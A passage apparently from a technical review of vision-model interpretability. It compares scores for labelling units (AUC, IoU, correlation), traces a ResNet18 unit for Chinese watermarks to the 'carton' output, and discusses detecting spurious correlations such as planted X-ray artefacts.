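Suppose 100 of 50,000 photographs show a concept, and a unit ranks all 100 above everything else, giving an AUC of 1. Deleting half of the 100 labels at random lowers the AUC only to 0.9995. Each of the 50 photographs that keep the label still outranks all 49,900 photographs without the concept and about half of the 50 that lost the label. It therefore ranks below only about 25 of the 49,950 unlabeled photographs.

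If the unit counts as active on its top 100 photographs, the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, because only 50 of those 100 still have the label. Correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71, and AUPRC to about 0.50.

Adding labels has a much larger effect on the AUC. If 100 random photographs also get the label, half of the labelled photographs still rank at the top, but the other half rank no better than chance, so the AUC drops to about 0.75. With the roles swapped, the AUC falls to 0.75 when labels are removed but only to 0.999 when they are added, so each version barely changes in response to one kind of mistake.

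The cause is the rarity of the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated units that match a concept perfectly and removed half of the labels:

| Concept fraction | Fall in AUC | Fall in IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.166 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.026 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% (one ImageNet class) | 0.0003 | 0.50 |

The results for real units fit this. In both groups of bird-feature detectors, the AUC fell for every unit, because each of those concepts appears in at least 5% of the images. Across the other six groups, it fell for only 37% of units on average.

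The overall figure of 52.8% is close to what a coin toss would give, so it doesn't show that the AUC detects half of all overly narrow labels. Hidden units rarely rank a concept's images perfectly, so after half of the labels are deleted at random, the average rank of the images still labeled is about as likely to rise as to fall. Accordingly, the AUC fell for 47% of the hidden units in a ResNet-50 and 50% of those in a ResNet-18.

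The output units of a vision transformer fail for a different reason. The AUC usually falls, but by very little, because these units rank their own classes so well. It fell by more than 0.001 for 21% of the units and by more than 0.0001 for 78%. So the AUC of a near-perfect unit often changes in the right direction, but by too little to rely on.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested real subcategories, since real concepts don't lose labels at random. For 400 units representing broad WordNet categories, they replaced each category with its largest subcategory. AUC fell for 54% of the units, IoU for 92%, and correlation for all of them. When they instead deleted a random half of each category's labels, AUC fell for 52%.

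INVERT's search disadvantages broad concepts more than either version of the test does, because it looks for the part with the highest AUC. The AUC of a broad label is close to an average of its parts' AUCs, as the arithmetic for Neuron 88 showed, so some part will nearly always score at least as well as the whole.

The scores that pass have weaknesses too. IoU fell for only 57% of the output units of a scene classifier, and AUPRC for 84%. The activation threshold may be one reason for the low IoU figure. Suppose a unit counts as active on only 50 photographs, all of which show a concept that appears in 500. The IoU is 0.1, and removing half of the labels lowers it only to 0.09. For the two groups of hidden units, the test treated the concept with the highest IoU as the correct one, which probably improved IoU's results.

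### Ranking scores on units with known concepts

A score could fail the missing-labels test and still work well in practice if none of the candidate concepts were too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on units whose concepts they knew, mostly output units. They scored every unit against every concept and checked whether correct pairs ranked above wrong ones. This measure is 1 if every correct pair comes first and close to 0 for random guessing.

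Averaged over ten set-ups, correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, IoU at 0.81 and INVERT's AUC at 0.76. Cosine similarity has a serious flaw, however. Adding 1 to every activation doesn't change how well a unit separates anything, but it cut cosine similarity's score on one group of bird-feature detectors from 0.90 to 0.04.

The candidate list made a large difference. For a vision transformer with only the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates, correlation and IoU were nearly perfect, at 0.9998 and 0.9989, and the AUC reached 0.94. When the test also included 400 broader categories and matching units, correlation fell to 0.94, IoU to 0.88 and the AUC to 0.81. The AUC did much better on the bird features, which are common in their dataset, ranking second of 17 in one set-up and third in the other.

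This comparison is somewhat unfair to INVERT because it ranks pairs from different units together, while INVERT only compares labels for the same unit. A wrong label with an AUC of 0.99 for one unit counts against the score if the right label for another unit has 0.98. The units are also mostly output units, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may behave differently. The missing-labels test is stronger evidence against the AUC because the AUC fails it for a mathematical reason that applies to any kind of unit.

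### High AUC with low IoU

The two-concept labels that Bykov and colleagues found for the fourth layer of a ResNet18 scene classifier look like an example of this failure. They had a mean AUC of 0.997 but a mean IoU of 0.002. For the same layer, Compositional Explanations found formulas of the same length with a mean AUC of 0.831 and a mean IoU of 0.076.

If these labels cover very few photographs, that alone could explain the low IoU. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, so the IoU can't exceed the concept's share of the pixels divided by 0.5%. Suppose only one photograph in 10,000 satisfies a formula, and the object fills a tenth of that photograph. The concept then covers 0.001% of the pixels, and the IoU is at most 0.002 even if the unit responds in exactly the right place. But if the photograph is among the 30 that activate the unit most, the AUC is at least 0.997.

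But rarity can't be the whole explanation. The unit that INVERT labelled "ocean" had an IoU of zero for that concept, so its strongest responses were never on the ocean. A shortage of photographs wouldn't cause that. The IoU also fell only in this layer, from 0.006 with one concept to 0.002 with two. In the other three layers that Bykov and colleagues examined, the AUC rose just as sharply, but the mean IoU rose too, from about 0.001 to about 0.003. They don't report the concept fractions of these labels, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from rare concepts.

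They also cite Neuron 269 in the fourth layer as evidence against IoU. Its concepts with the highest AUC included "throne room", "indoor apse" and "fur", while those with the highest IoU included "nursery", "cradle" and "attic". The four photographs that most activated the neuron looked much more like the high-AUC concepts.

This is weaker support than it seems. "Most activating" here presumably refers to the average over the whole photograph, which is also what INVERT ranks, so the comparison favours INVERT's labels. Four photographs also can't show whether a label is too narrow. If a unit responds to ornate interiors and its top four photographs all happen to show throne rooms, "throne room" will look like a perfect description.

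### What a minimum concept fraction repairs

Bykov and colleagues recognised before the 2025 tests that their search often returns narrow labels, so they gave INVERT a minimum concept fraction. Their main analysis used minimums of 0, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%.

By the arithmetic above, removing half of the labels lowers a perfect unit's AUC by about a quarter of the concept fraction. This drop exceeds 0.001 when the fraction is above roughly 0.4%. A perfect unit would therefore pass the missing-labels test with a minimum concept fraction of 0.5% or 1%, but not with 0.2%.

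For a real unit, passing by such a small margin means little. A concept might have 500 photographs, or 1% of the dataset, that on average outrank 95% of the photographs without the concept, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The AUCs of random halves of those 500 would then have a standard deviation of about 0.15/√500, or 0.007, nearly three times the fall of 0.0025 that the narrower label should cause.

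A label can also meet the minimum and still be much narrower than the concept the unit separates. Suppose a unit ranks photographs of all 118 dog breeds in ImageNet above everything else. "Dog" covers 11.8% of the photographs and has an AUC of 1. A label for ten random breeds covers 1% and has a lower AUC, about 0.945. But a label for the ten breeds that activate the unit most also has an AUC of 1. If the unit ranked even one photograph of another breed below a photograph without a dog, this narrower label would have a higher AUC than "dog".

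A minimum that is too high causes the opposite mistake. A unit that detects a single class can't get its correct label under a minimum of 1%, because every label must then cover at least ten classes. To choose the right minimum, a user would already need to know roughly how broad the unit's concept is. The minimum is still useful for ruling out the worst cases, such as formulas that only one or two photographs satisfy.

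Another option is to replace the AUC with correlation or AUPRC. Both need only the activations and image labels that INVERT already uses, so nobody would have to draw masks. But correlation is sensitive to extreme activations, and either score would lose the AUC's direct link to the Mann–Whitney test.

Oikarinen and colleagues also combined the two versions of the AUC by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. In the example with 100 photographs, removing half of the labels lowers the combined score from 1 to 0.86. When they removed labels for hidden units in the ResNet-50, the combined score fell for 89% of units, just short of their 90% mark, compared with 47% for INVERT's AUC alone. When they added labels, the combined score fell for 99.9% of units.

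### CoSy: testing labels with generated images

One way to check a label for a hidden unit is to create new images of the concept and see whether they activate the unit. *CoSy*, short for Concept Synthesis, does this in three steps:

1. An image generator draws pictures from the label, typically 50, using a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label.
2. The network processes these pictures along with a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation data.
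3. The AUC measures how often a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. A second score measures the difference between the two groups' mean activations, in standard deviations of the control group.

Kopf and colleagues first tested this on output units. The correct labels had a mean AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in each of four networks, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random labels. They then compared labelling methods on 50 random units from a late layer of each of six networks. INVERT used single concepts, and CLIP-Dissect chose from 20,000 common English words plus the dataset's own labels.

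| Network | Training data | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

MILAN, the method that generates its own descriptions, scored between 0.44 and 0.65. Some of its descriptions, such as "white areas" and "nothing", were too vague for an image generator to produce useful images from them.

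Most of the gaps between INVERT and CLIP-Dissect are too small to matter. Given 50 units per network and the reported spread between units, the two methods differ by more than two standard errors only on ViT-B/16, where INVERT is better, and on DINO, where it is much worse. A plausible explanation for the DINO result is that DINO learned from images without class labels, so its units may fit ImageNet's classes less well, and CLIP-Dissect had many more words to choose from. Kopf and colleagues don't test this explanation.

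CoSy isn't an independent test of INVERT, because three of its six authors also worked on INVERT and both methods use the AUC. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that the shared score may favour INVERT. When methods are scored by the difference in means, CLIP-Dissect came out ahead on five of the six networks (all but ViT-B/16).

Oikarinen and colleagues raise a more basic objection. CoSy counts the generated pictures as the only examples of the concept and all control photographs as counterexamples, even those that show the same thing. The labels are therefore incomplete, as in the missing-labels test, so the evaluation needs a score that missing labels don't affect. Both of CoSy's scores largely meet this requirement, but such a score can't show that a label is too narrow. If a unit responds to all kinds of truck, 50 pictures of garbage trucks will activate it strongly and "garbage truck"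 will score close to 1. "Truck" may score lower if some of the generated trucks are of kinds that activate the unit less.

One of CoSy's checks illustrates the objection. Kopf and colleagues removed the photographs of the correct class from the control set and found that the AUC for correct labels stayed the same to two decimal places in all four networks. The check was almost certain to pass, because removing 50 of 50,000 photographs can change the AUC by at most about 0.001, but they present the result as a sign of reliability.

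Generated pictures may also represent broad labels poorly. Kopf and colleagues generated pictures for "ladybug", "pug" and the increasingly general WordNet terms above them, up to "entity". They found no relation between how general a term was and how similar its pictures were. If the pictures for "truck" all show similar trucks, the test provides little evidence about the rest of the category. An overly broad label could then score well too. Kopf and colleagues leave open how broad a label should be, and note that "a round object" may be more useful than "a tennis ball" if someone plans to use the network on other kinds of images.

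### Select, Hypothesize and Verify

The 2026 method of Ji and colleagues includes a similar check in the labelling. It first selects units with a clear preference, defined as a 99th-percentile activation at least about ten times the median. It then takes the 20 images that activate each unit most, crops them to the most active region and groups similar crops together. CLIP proposes two concepts for each group, so a unit that responds to several things can get several labels.

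The *activation rate* is the share of a concept's generated pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original dataset does. The method discards concepts with a below-average rate and then recalculates the average from those that remain.

This verification step inflates the mean rate of 86% reported earlier for a ResNet-50. Without it, the rate was 73%, which is fairer to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58%, although selecting units with clear preferences still raises it. Without selection, grouping or verification, the mean rate was 46%.

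The method also depends on how well the generator can produce the relevant kind of image. The mean rate was 75% for a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated aerial images looked noticeably different from real ones.

The activation rate is what Oikarinen and colleagues call precision, and precision fails the missing-labels test. It fell for only 46% of units when they removed labels, but for 99.8% when they added labels. Verification can therefore detect a label that is wrong or too broad, but not one that is too narrow.

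The 99% threshold makes matters worse for broad concepts. Only 500 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs exceed it, but 5,900 show dogs. If a unit responds to all dogs and ranks them above everything else, and the generated dogs are like those in the dataset, only about 8% of the generated dogs would count as activating the unit. The correct label "dog" would fail, while a label for the kind of dog the unit responds to most could pass easily.

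Detecting labels that are too narrow also requires checking what share of the real images that activate the unit fit the label. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having human raters estimate this share from only the most activating images, then combining it with the activation rate on generated images. "Garbage truck" would then score well on the generated images but poorly on the real ones, because many of the unit's strongest responses would be to other trucks.

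## The watermark unit in ResNet18: tracing a class decision across layers

Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) that many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of someone who works there. A network trained on these photographs can learn to associate the watermark with cartons. Bykov and colleagues used INVERT to find a unit in ResNet18 that responds to such watermarks, then followed its connection to the "carton" output. They already knew about the watermarks, so their task was easier than finding an artefact that nobody suspects.

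### Neuron 154 gets a second label

Neuron 154 is one of 512 units in the network's average-pooling layer. INVERT first searched for a single concept among the usual 1,473, with no minimum fraction, and returned "African chameleon". It could not have returned Chinese writing, because that was not one of the 1,473 concepts.

Bykov and colleagues then made 100 more images by overlaying random text on randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, using Chinese text for 50 and Latin text for the other 50. When they added these images and the two new concepts, the unit's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

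The simple rule for merging the datasets, as with the flowers and portraits, marks each one's concepts as absent from the other, which is not quite accurate in either direction here. The new images are ImageNet photographs, so they still show dogs or trucks under the writing. Some of the original photographs may already have Chinese watermarks. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, found two such watermarks in a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. At that rate, about 100 of the 50,000 validation photographs would have an unlabelled watermark, which could lower the AUC for "Chinese text" by at most 0.002.

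An AUC of 0.99 means that, on average, an image with Chinese text ranks below only about 500 of the other 50,050 images. It doesn't show that the unit responds more strongly to Chinese than to other writing, because only 50 of those other images have Latin text. Even if all 50 outranked every Chinese one, the AUC could still be as high as 0.999. The evidence for a stronger response to Chinese is that "Latin text" was also on the list and scored lower, possibly by very little. Comparing the two sets of 50 directly would be a better test.

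The old label may still be correct despite the new one. Adding 100 images to 50,000 can change the AUC for "African chameleon" by only about 0.002, so Neuron 154 separates chameleons about as well as it did before. It may respond to both concepts, but a search for a single concept returns only the highest-scoring one.

The unit's label also depends on the choice of photographs. According to Li and colleagues, none of the "carton" photographs in the validation set has the watermark. Many in the training set do, so if INVERT had used those, it might have labelled the unit "carton", and the unit would have looked like an ordinary box detector.

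### From the unit to "carton"

In ResNet18, the average-pooling layer is the last one before the output, and the connection is linear. The score for "carton" is

score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂

where a₁ to a₅₁₂ are the units' activations, w₁ to w₅₁₂ are their weights into "carton", and b is a constant. Bykov and colleagues labelled all 512 units and looked at the three with the largest weights. One was Neuron 296, which detects boxes, and another was Neuron 154. They call these units and their connections the "carton" circuit.

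For this step they used formulas of three concepts and a minimum concept fraction of 0.2%, so a label had to cover at least 101 of the 50,100 images. "Chinese text" covers only 50, so it can't be the whole label, and more than half of the images the label covers must show something else. The earlier search for a single concept is better evidence for the name.

A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect, because a unit adds its weight times its activation. The numbers below are hypothetical.

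| Unit | Weight | Activation on a plain carton | Added to score | Activation on a watermarked carton | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 296 (box) | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 154 (Chinese text) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 | 2.0 |

Here, Neuron 154 has the larger weight but contributes almost nothing unless the watermark is present. The network also picks the class with the highest score, so a unit's effect on the choice depends on how much it raises the score for "carton" compared with other classes. If Neuron 154 raised the scores for "carton" and "safe" equally, it would not help the network choose between them.

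Bykov and colleagues also split the heat map for one photograph of a watermarked carton. They made it with Grad-CAM, which weights each channel's activation map by how strongly the class score depends on that channel, adds up the maps, and sets negative totals to zero. This is an approximation in most layers, but it is nearly exact in the last convolutional layer of ResNet18 because each activation aₖ is the average of 49 grid cells. Each cell of channel k therefore adds wₖ/49 times its value to the score, and the heat map is the sum of 512 maps, one per unit, before negative totals are set to zero.

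In the smaller maps, Neuron 296 marked the box and Neuron 154 marked only the watermark. The maps agree with the neurons' labels and also show location, which INVERT discards when it averages each grid. However, they come from a single photograph, and they are coarse because each of the 49 cells can depend on most of the picture.

### Adding watermarks and removing units

The large weight and the high AUC suggest that ResNet18 relies on watermarks to recognise cartons. A direct test would be to alter the watermark or the unit and check whether the model's predictions change.

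Li and colleagues did this by adding a transparent watermark to the centre of all 50,000 validation photographs. The watermark was the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times. This differs from the writing on the training photographs, so a network that responded to it would be using the presence of such writing, not a particular factory's name. Their main test network was ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18.

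| Network | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark (points) | Change for "carton" photographs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |

The last column is the most convincing evidence that the networks learned something about watermarks. ResNet-50 identified 24 of the 50 carton photographs without the watermark and 44 with it. Because a watermark hides part of the object, it could lower overall accuracy even if no network had learned anything about watermarks, but it shouldn't make cartons easier to recognise.

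ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, but the average probability it assigned to "carton" rose only from 0.07% to 7.6%, so many of its new mistakes were probably predictions of other classes.

Bykov, Müller and Höhne looked for those classes in 20 networks, including ResNet18. They took 998 ImageNet images and made a watermarked copy of each by adding seven random characters in a random place. They then measured how well each output unit separated the copies from the originals. The resulting AUC is stronger evidence than an ordinary one because the two groups contain the same photographs, so only the watermark can explain a difference.

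Outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also responded strongly to Chinese watermarks. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to them. Some outputs had reliably lower scores when the watermark was present. Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits had weaker effects, mostly on classes that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". This difference suggests that the networks learned something specific to Chinese watermarks, though the AUC doesn't show how often the watermark changed the final answer.

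None of this isolates the effect of Neuron 154, because Bykov, Müller and Höhne found several units in ResNet18's last hidden layer that separated watermarked from ordinary images with an AUC above 0.95 or below 0.05. The "carton" output may therefore depend on a group of units, and removing one might change little. Other kinds of writing could also contribute. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), carton photographs often have a domain name or timestamp in the bottom-right corner.

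The closest thing to a removal test used a different network, DenseNet-161. Bykov, Müller and Höhne kept its hidden layers fixed and trained a new output layer on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. Some of the new outputs were sensitive to Chinese watermarks. This sensitivity presumably came from the hidden units, since few Caltech photographs are likely to have such watermarks. They then ranked the hidden units by sensitivity and retrained the output layer without the most sensitive ones. Leaving out 0.5% of the units, or about 11 of 2,208, greatly reduced the outputs' sensitivity, and leaving out as many as 10% did not significantly affect accuracy.

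This is good evidence that much of the sensitivity reached the outputs through a few units. The new output layer could have picked up the watermark from the remaining units, but it mostly didn't. The experiment doesn't show how setting Neuron 154 to zero in the original ResNet18 would affect "carton".

That test would take little computation, because removing the unit lowers the "carton" score by exactly its weight times its activation. But it would have to use watermarked photographs. Removing a pure watermark detector would barely affect the "carton" score on the ordinary validation set, where none of the cartons has a watermark, so the unit would look unimportant. A better test would add the watermark to each photograph and measure how much of the resulting rise in the "carton" score disappears when Neuron 154, or the whole group of sensitive units, is set to zero.

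### Building a boathouse detector

Bykov and colleagues also combined labelled units by hand to detect something new. For each ImageNet concept, they picked the unit with the highest AUC among the 1,024 in the last hidden layer of the vision transformer ViT L/16. This gave Neuron 61 for "boat", Neuron 899 for "house" and Neuron 575 for "lakeside". They reasoned that a photograph of a boathouse should activate all three.

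Units can have very different scales, so each one was first standardised by subtracting its mean over the ImageNet validation set and dividing by its standard deviation. The sigmoid function then mapped each result to a value between 0 and 1. A unit at its mean gets 0.5, and a unit one standard deviation above it gets 0.73.

They combined these values with *fuzzy logic*, which extends AND, OR and NOT to degrees of truth between 0 and 1. They used the Gödel version, in which AND is the minimum of the values, OR is the maximum, and NOT is 1 minus the value. The boathouse detector is therefore the minimum of the three units' values. The values in this table are again hypothetical.

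| Photograph | Boat unit | House unit | Lakeside unit | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boathouse | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Sailing boat on a lake | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| House on a city street | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The boat unit alone would rank the sailing boat first, and the house unit would rank the city street first. The minimum ranks the boathouse first because only that photograph activates all three units.

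Bykov and colleagues tested the detector on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs they had not used to choose the units. The minimum of the three units separated boathouses from other scenes with a higher AUC than any of the units alone. They built six such detectors for different Places365 classes and report that the combinations outperformed the individual units.

The result supports the labels, since a combination based on wrong labels would be unlikely to work on new photographs. But "boathouse" is a poor example of a new concept, because it is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the network had already trained on it. Comparing the combination with the single unit that best separates ImageNet's own boathouses would be a much harder test than comparing it with a general boat detector.

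The researchers chose Gödel's version after comparing it with three others on output units, whose correct concepts they knew. They built 1,000 random formulas of each length and measured how well the combined units separated the images that satisfied each formula from those that didn't. The next table shows how the four versions combine values of 0.9 and 0.3.

| Version | 0.9 AND 0.3 | 0.9 OR 0.3 |
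|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Yager (p = 2) | 0.29 | 0.95 |

Gödel's version held up best as formulas grew longer, probably because some of the others reach their upper limit of 1. Łukasiewicz's OR adds the values and stops at 1, so two units at their means are enough to reach it (0.5 + 0.5 = 1). A large share of the images then tie at the top, and the AUC can't reflect any difference between them. Yager's OR reaches 1 with four such units. The product version never quite reaches 1, but every extra unit raises the result, even one unrelated to the image. Gödel's OR takes the maximum, so an unrelated unit changes the result only if it has the highest value.

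Another advantage of Gödel's version here is that the AUC doesn't depend on the choice of sigmoid, though it does depend on how the units are standardised. The sigmoid preserves order, so taking the minimum or maximum before or after applying it gives the same ranking of photographs.

### Classifying Caltech101 without training

A larger test used Caltech101, another collection of object photographs. Bykov and colleagues selected 46 of its classes, each with an exact or close match in ImageNet. For each class, they took the hidden unit with the highest AUC for the matching ImageNet concept and used its standardised value as the class score. They predicted the class with the highest score. They chose the units using ImageNet alone. They also tried using the minimum of the best two, five or ten units as the score for each class.

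| Units per class | AlexNet | DenseNet161 | EfficientNet B4 | ViT L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.9% | 62.5% | 40.0% | 47.1% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 70.5% | 69.2% | 60.8% |
| 5 | 40.2% | 75.0% | 80.9% | 78.3% |
| 10 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 86.1% | 79.5% |
| Trained output layer | 91.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% | 98.3% |
| Random guessing | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Even one unit per class did far better than guessing, so the labels carry over to photographs from another source. But a trained layer did much better still. For EfficientNet B4, the error rate was 13.9% with ten units per class and 5.2% with a layer trained on Caltech photographs.

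High AUCs don't guarantee high accuracy in this test, because an AUC measures how well one unit ranks different photographs, while classification compares different units on the same photograph. Suppose a "piano" unit reaches 2 standard deviations above its mean on pianos and stays below 1 on everything else, and a "chair" unit reaches 4 on chairs and 3 on pianos. Both have an AUC of 1, but the test classifies every piano as a chair. Training an output layer fixes this by adjusting the weights.

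Adding more units can help if they make different mistakes. The chair unit's mistake does no harm if a second chair unit stays low on pianos. But with a minimum, one unit that misses a piano can make the score too low even if the other nine respond well. This may be why AlexNet got worse with every increase and DenseNet161 did between five and ten units. An average would be less sensitive to a single bad unit, but Bykov and colleagues don't report trying one.

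The paper describes the procedure as fine-tuning without training. All 46 classes have counterparts in ImageNet, and the networks already have trained outputs for ImageNet's classes, so a user could compare the relevant outputs and ignore the rest. That would also require no Caltech photographs and would probably be more accurate. The experiment is more useful as a check on the labels of hidden units than as a practical method.

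### One step of the hierarchy

Bykov and colleagues present the circuits as a way to interpret the hierarchical structure of a network's decisions. The "carton" circuit covers only the last step, from the final hidden layer to the output. This step is the easiest to interpret because each unit's contribution is a single multiplication and the contributions are added together.

The decision is harder to trace through earlier layers. The convolutional layers of ResNet18 set negative totals to zero, so the effect of one unit depends on the outputs of the others. If a unit receives 3 from one input and −5 from another, its output is zero, and removing the first input changes nothing. Removing the second raises the output to 3. The layers also have skip connections, which carry a block's input past some of its layers and add it to their output, so a feature can reach Neuron 154 by several routes.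 A large weight between two units in these layers is therefore much weaker evidence of influence than a large weight into "carton".

The circuit doesn't show how Neuron 154 comes to detect Chinese text. The neuron might combine units that detect short strokes, or it might respond to any dense pattern of thin lines, which could also explain the chameleons. The last layer's weights aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

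The circuit also shows only three of the layer's 512 units, and Bykov and colleagues don't report how much of the "carton" score those three account for. The other 509 could together contribute more, even if each contributes little. One could test this by setting those 509 units to their average values and checking whether the network still recognises cartons. Bykov and colleagues drew similar circuits for "safe" and "monitor", two of the other classes that respond to watermarks, but those show only the three or four units with the largest weights.

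Later work has also mostly stayed near the output. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (2025) introduces VisionLogic, which turns units in the final layers into yes-or-no statements and learns logical rules that connect them to classes. VisionLogic derives its rules from the network's behaviour, whereas Bykov and colleagues wrote the boathouse formula by intuition. Bykov's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks* (2026), develops a framework that breaks a network's decisions into combinations of a few concepts. For the "carton" class, such a breakdown would be most useful if it included the combined contributions of all the watermark-sensitive units, since Neuron 154 is only one of them.

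## Spurious correlations: planted artefacts and misaligned probes

A *spurious correlation* is a feature that predicts a concept or class in the data without being part of it, as water predicts boats. A network may rely on such a feature, as ResNet18 seems to rely on Chinese watermarks to recognise cartons. A researcher may also mislabel a unit, calling it a boat detector when it detects water. Either problem can occur without the other. The watermark unit isaptly labelled "Chinese text", even though the network seems to use it to recognise cartons. Calling a water unit a boat detector is wrong even if the network never uses that unit to recognise boats.

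### A water unit labelled "boat"

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on every image with water and 0 on every image without water. Water appears in 90% of boat images and 10% of non-boat images. If we pair a random boat image with a random non-boat image, the probability that the boat image has the higher activation is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The two tie if both have water or neither does. The probability of a tie is 0.09 + 0.09, or 0.18. Counting ties as half, the AUC for "boat" is 0.90.

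With 50 boat images and 50 others, that is about eight standard deviations above 0.5, and the p-value is around 10⁻¹⁵. The activations differ between boat images and other images, but the test can't identify the cause.

Splitting the images by water as well as by boat reveals the mistake. For 1,000 images with boats and 1,000 without, the groups are as follows.

| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
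| Boat | 900 images, activation 1 | 100 images, activation 0 |
| No boat | 100 images, activation 1 | 900 images, activation 0 |

Every pair ties among the images with water, and also among the images without it, so the AUC for "boat" is 0.5 in both groups. If we keep only the 200 images that show a boat or water but not both, the AUC is 0. This split requires a label for water, so somebody has to suspect water first.

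Even a perfect AUC doesn't rule out this kind of mixture. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to boats. Suppose a unit adds 1 for a boat and 0.5 for water. Its activation is 1 or 1.5 on images with a boat and 0 or 0.5 on images without one, so the AUC is 1, but adding water to an image still raises the activation by 0.5.

### Planting artefacts in X-rays and dog photographs

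To test whether explanation methods can reveal that a network relies on a spurious feature, researchers need networks whose reliance on such features is already known. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such networks by planting artefacts in the training images. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised ten dog breeds. The artefacts were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The researchers paired each artefact with a single class, for example by putting the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

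They then verified that the networks relied on the artefacts by adding each artefact to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to another class. The *spurious score* is the share of these images that switched to the artefact's class. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every artefact and class. A high score is strong evidence of reliance, because only the artefact changes in each image. But the two categories leave out networks that rely on an artefact only partly, which are probably harder to detect.

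Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps, rankings of influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how a small step along a concept's direction changes a class score. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary TCAV concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The results depended on what the user chose to test:

- When the user tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the network's reliance on them.
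- When the user tested the blur, TCAV struggled to detect it, even though the user knew what to test for.
- When the user tested only the ordinary concepts, the scores for spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly, whichever artefact the network relied on.

The test is weak because it used so few concepts, but a user who saw only the scores for wrists and finger joints would have had no clear warning that a network relied on the tag. TCAV did avoid false alarms, whereas the heat maps often highlighted the tag in networks that didn't rely on it.

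The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for the spurious network.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible artefacts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
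| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Explanations seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful, but only those who saw TCAV scores and knew about the artefacts rated the network negatively. The ratings were also noisy. People who knew about the artefacts but saw no explanation gave the normal network a 3, lower than their rating for the spurious one.

### Finding artefacts that nobody has named

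One way around this is to generate the candidate concepts automatically. Adebayo and colleagues tried the first step of ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts for TCAV. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Later methods find candidates in the network's activations instead. *Position* (2025) argues that this is the best use for sparse autoencoders. They are no better than simple baselines at detecting a concept chosen in advance, but they can list concepts that nobody thought to look for.

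Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use the network's mistakes to identify suspicious candidates. They split a class's activations into about ten directions, then compute how the activations would have to change to correct each misclassified image. Suppose a network has learned to associate waterbirds with water and misclassifies a waterbird photographed on land. The bird is already in the picture, so the correction mostly adds "water". For a misclassified landbird photographed over water, the correction removes "water". If corrections often add a direction to images wrongly excluded from a class and remove it from images wrongly included, that direction is probably spurious.

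On Waterbirds, a dataset with this correlation built in, most of the highest-scoring directions represented the background. Suppressing them raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 17.9 percentage points. The method worked less well on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which gender predicts blond hair. The suspicious directions had an average correlation with gender of only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for other directions. Suppressing them still raised the worst group's accuracy by up to 10.4 points. The method also needs images on which the artefact causes a mistake, and there may be none if every carton in the held-out set has a watermark and nothing else does.

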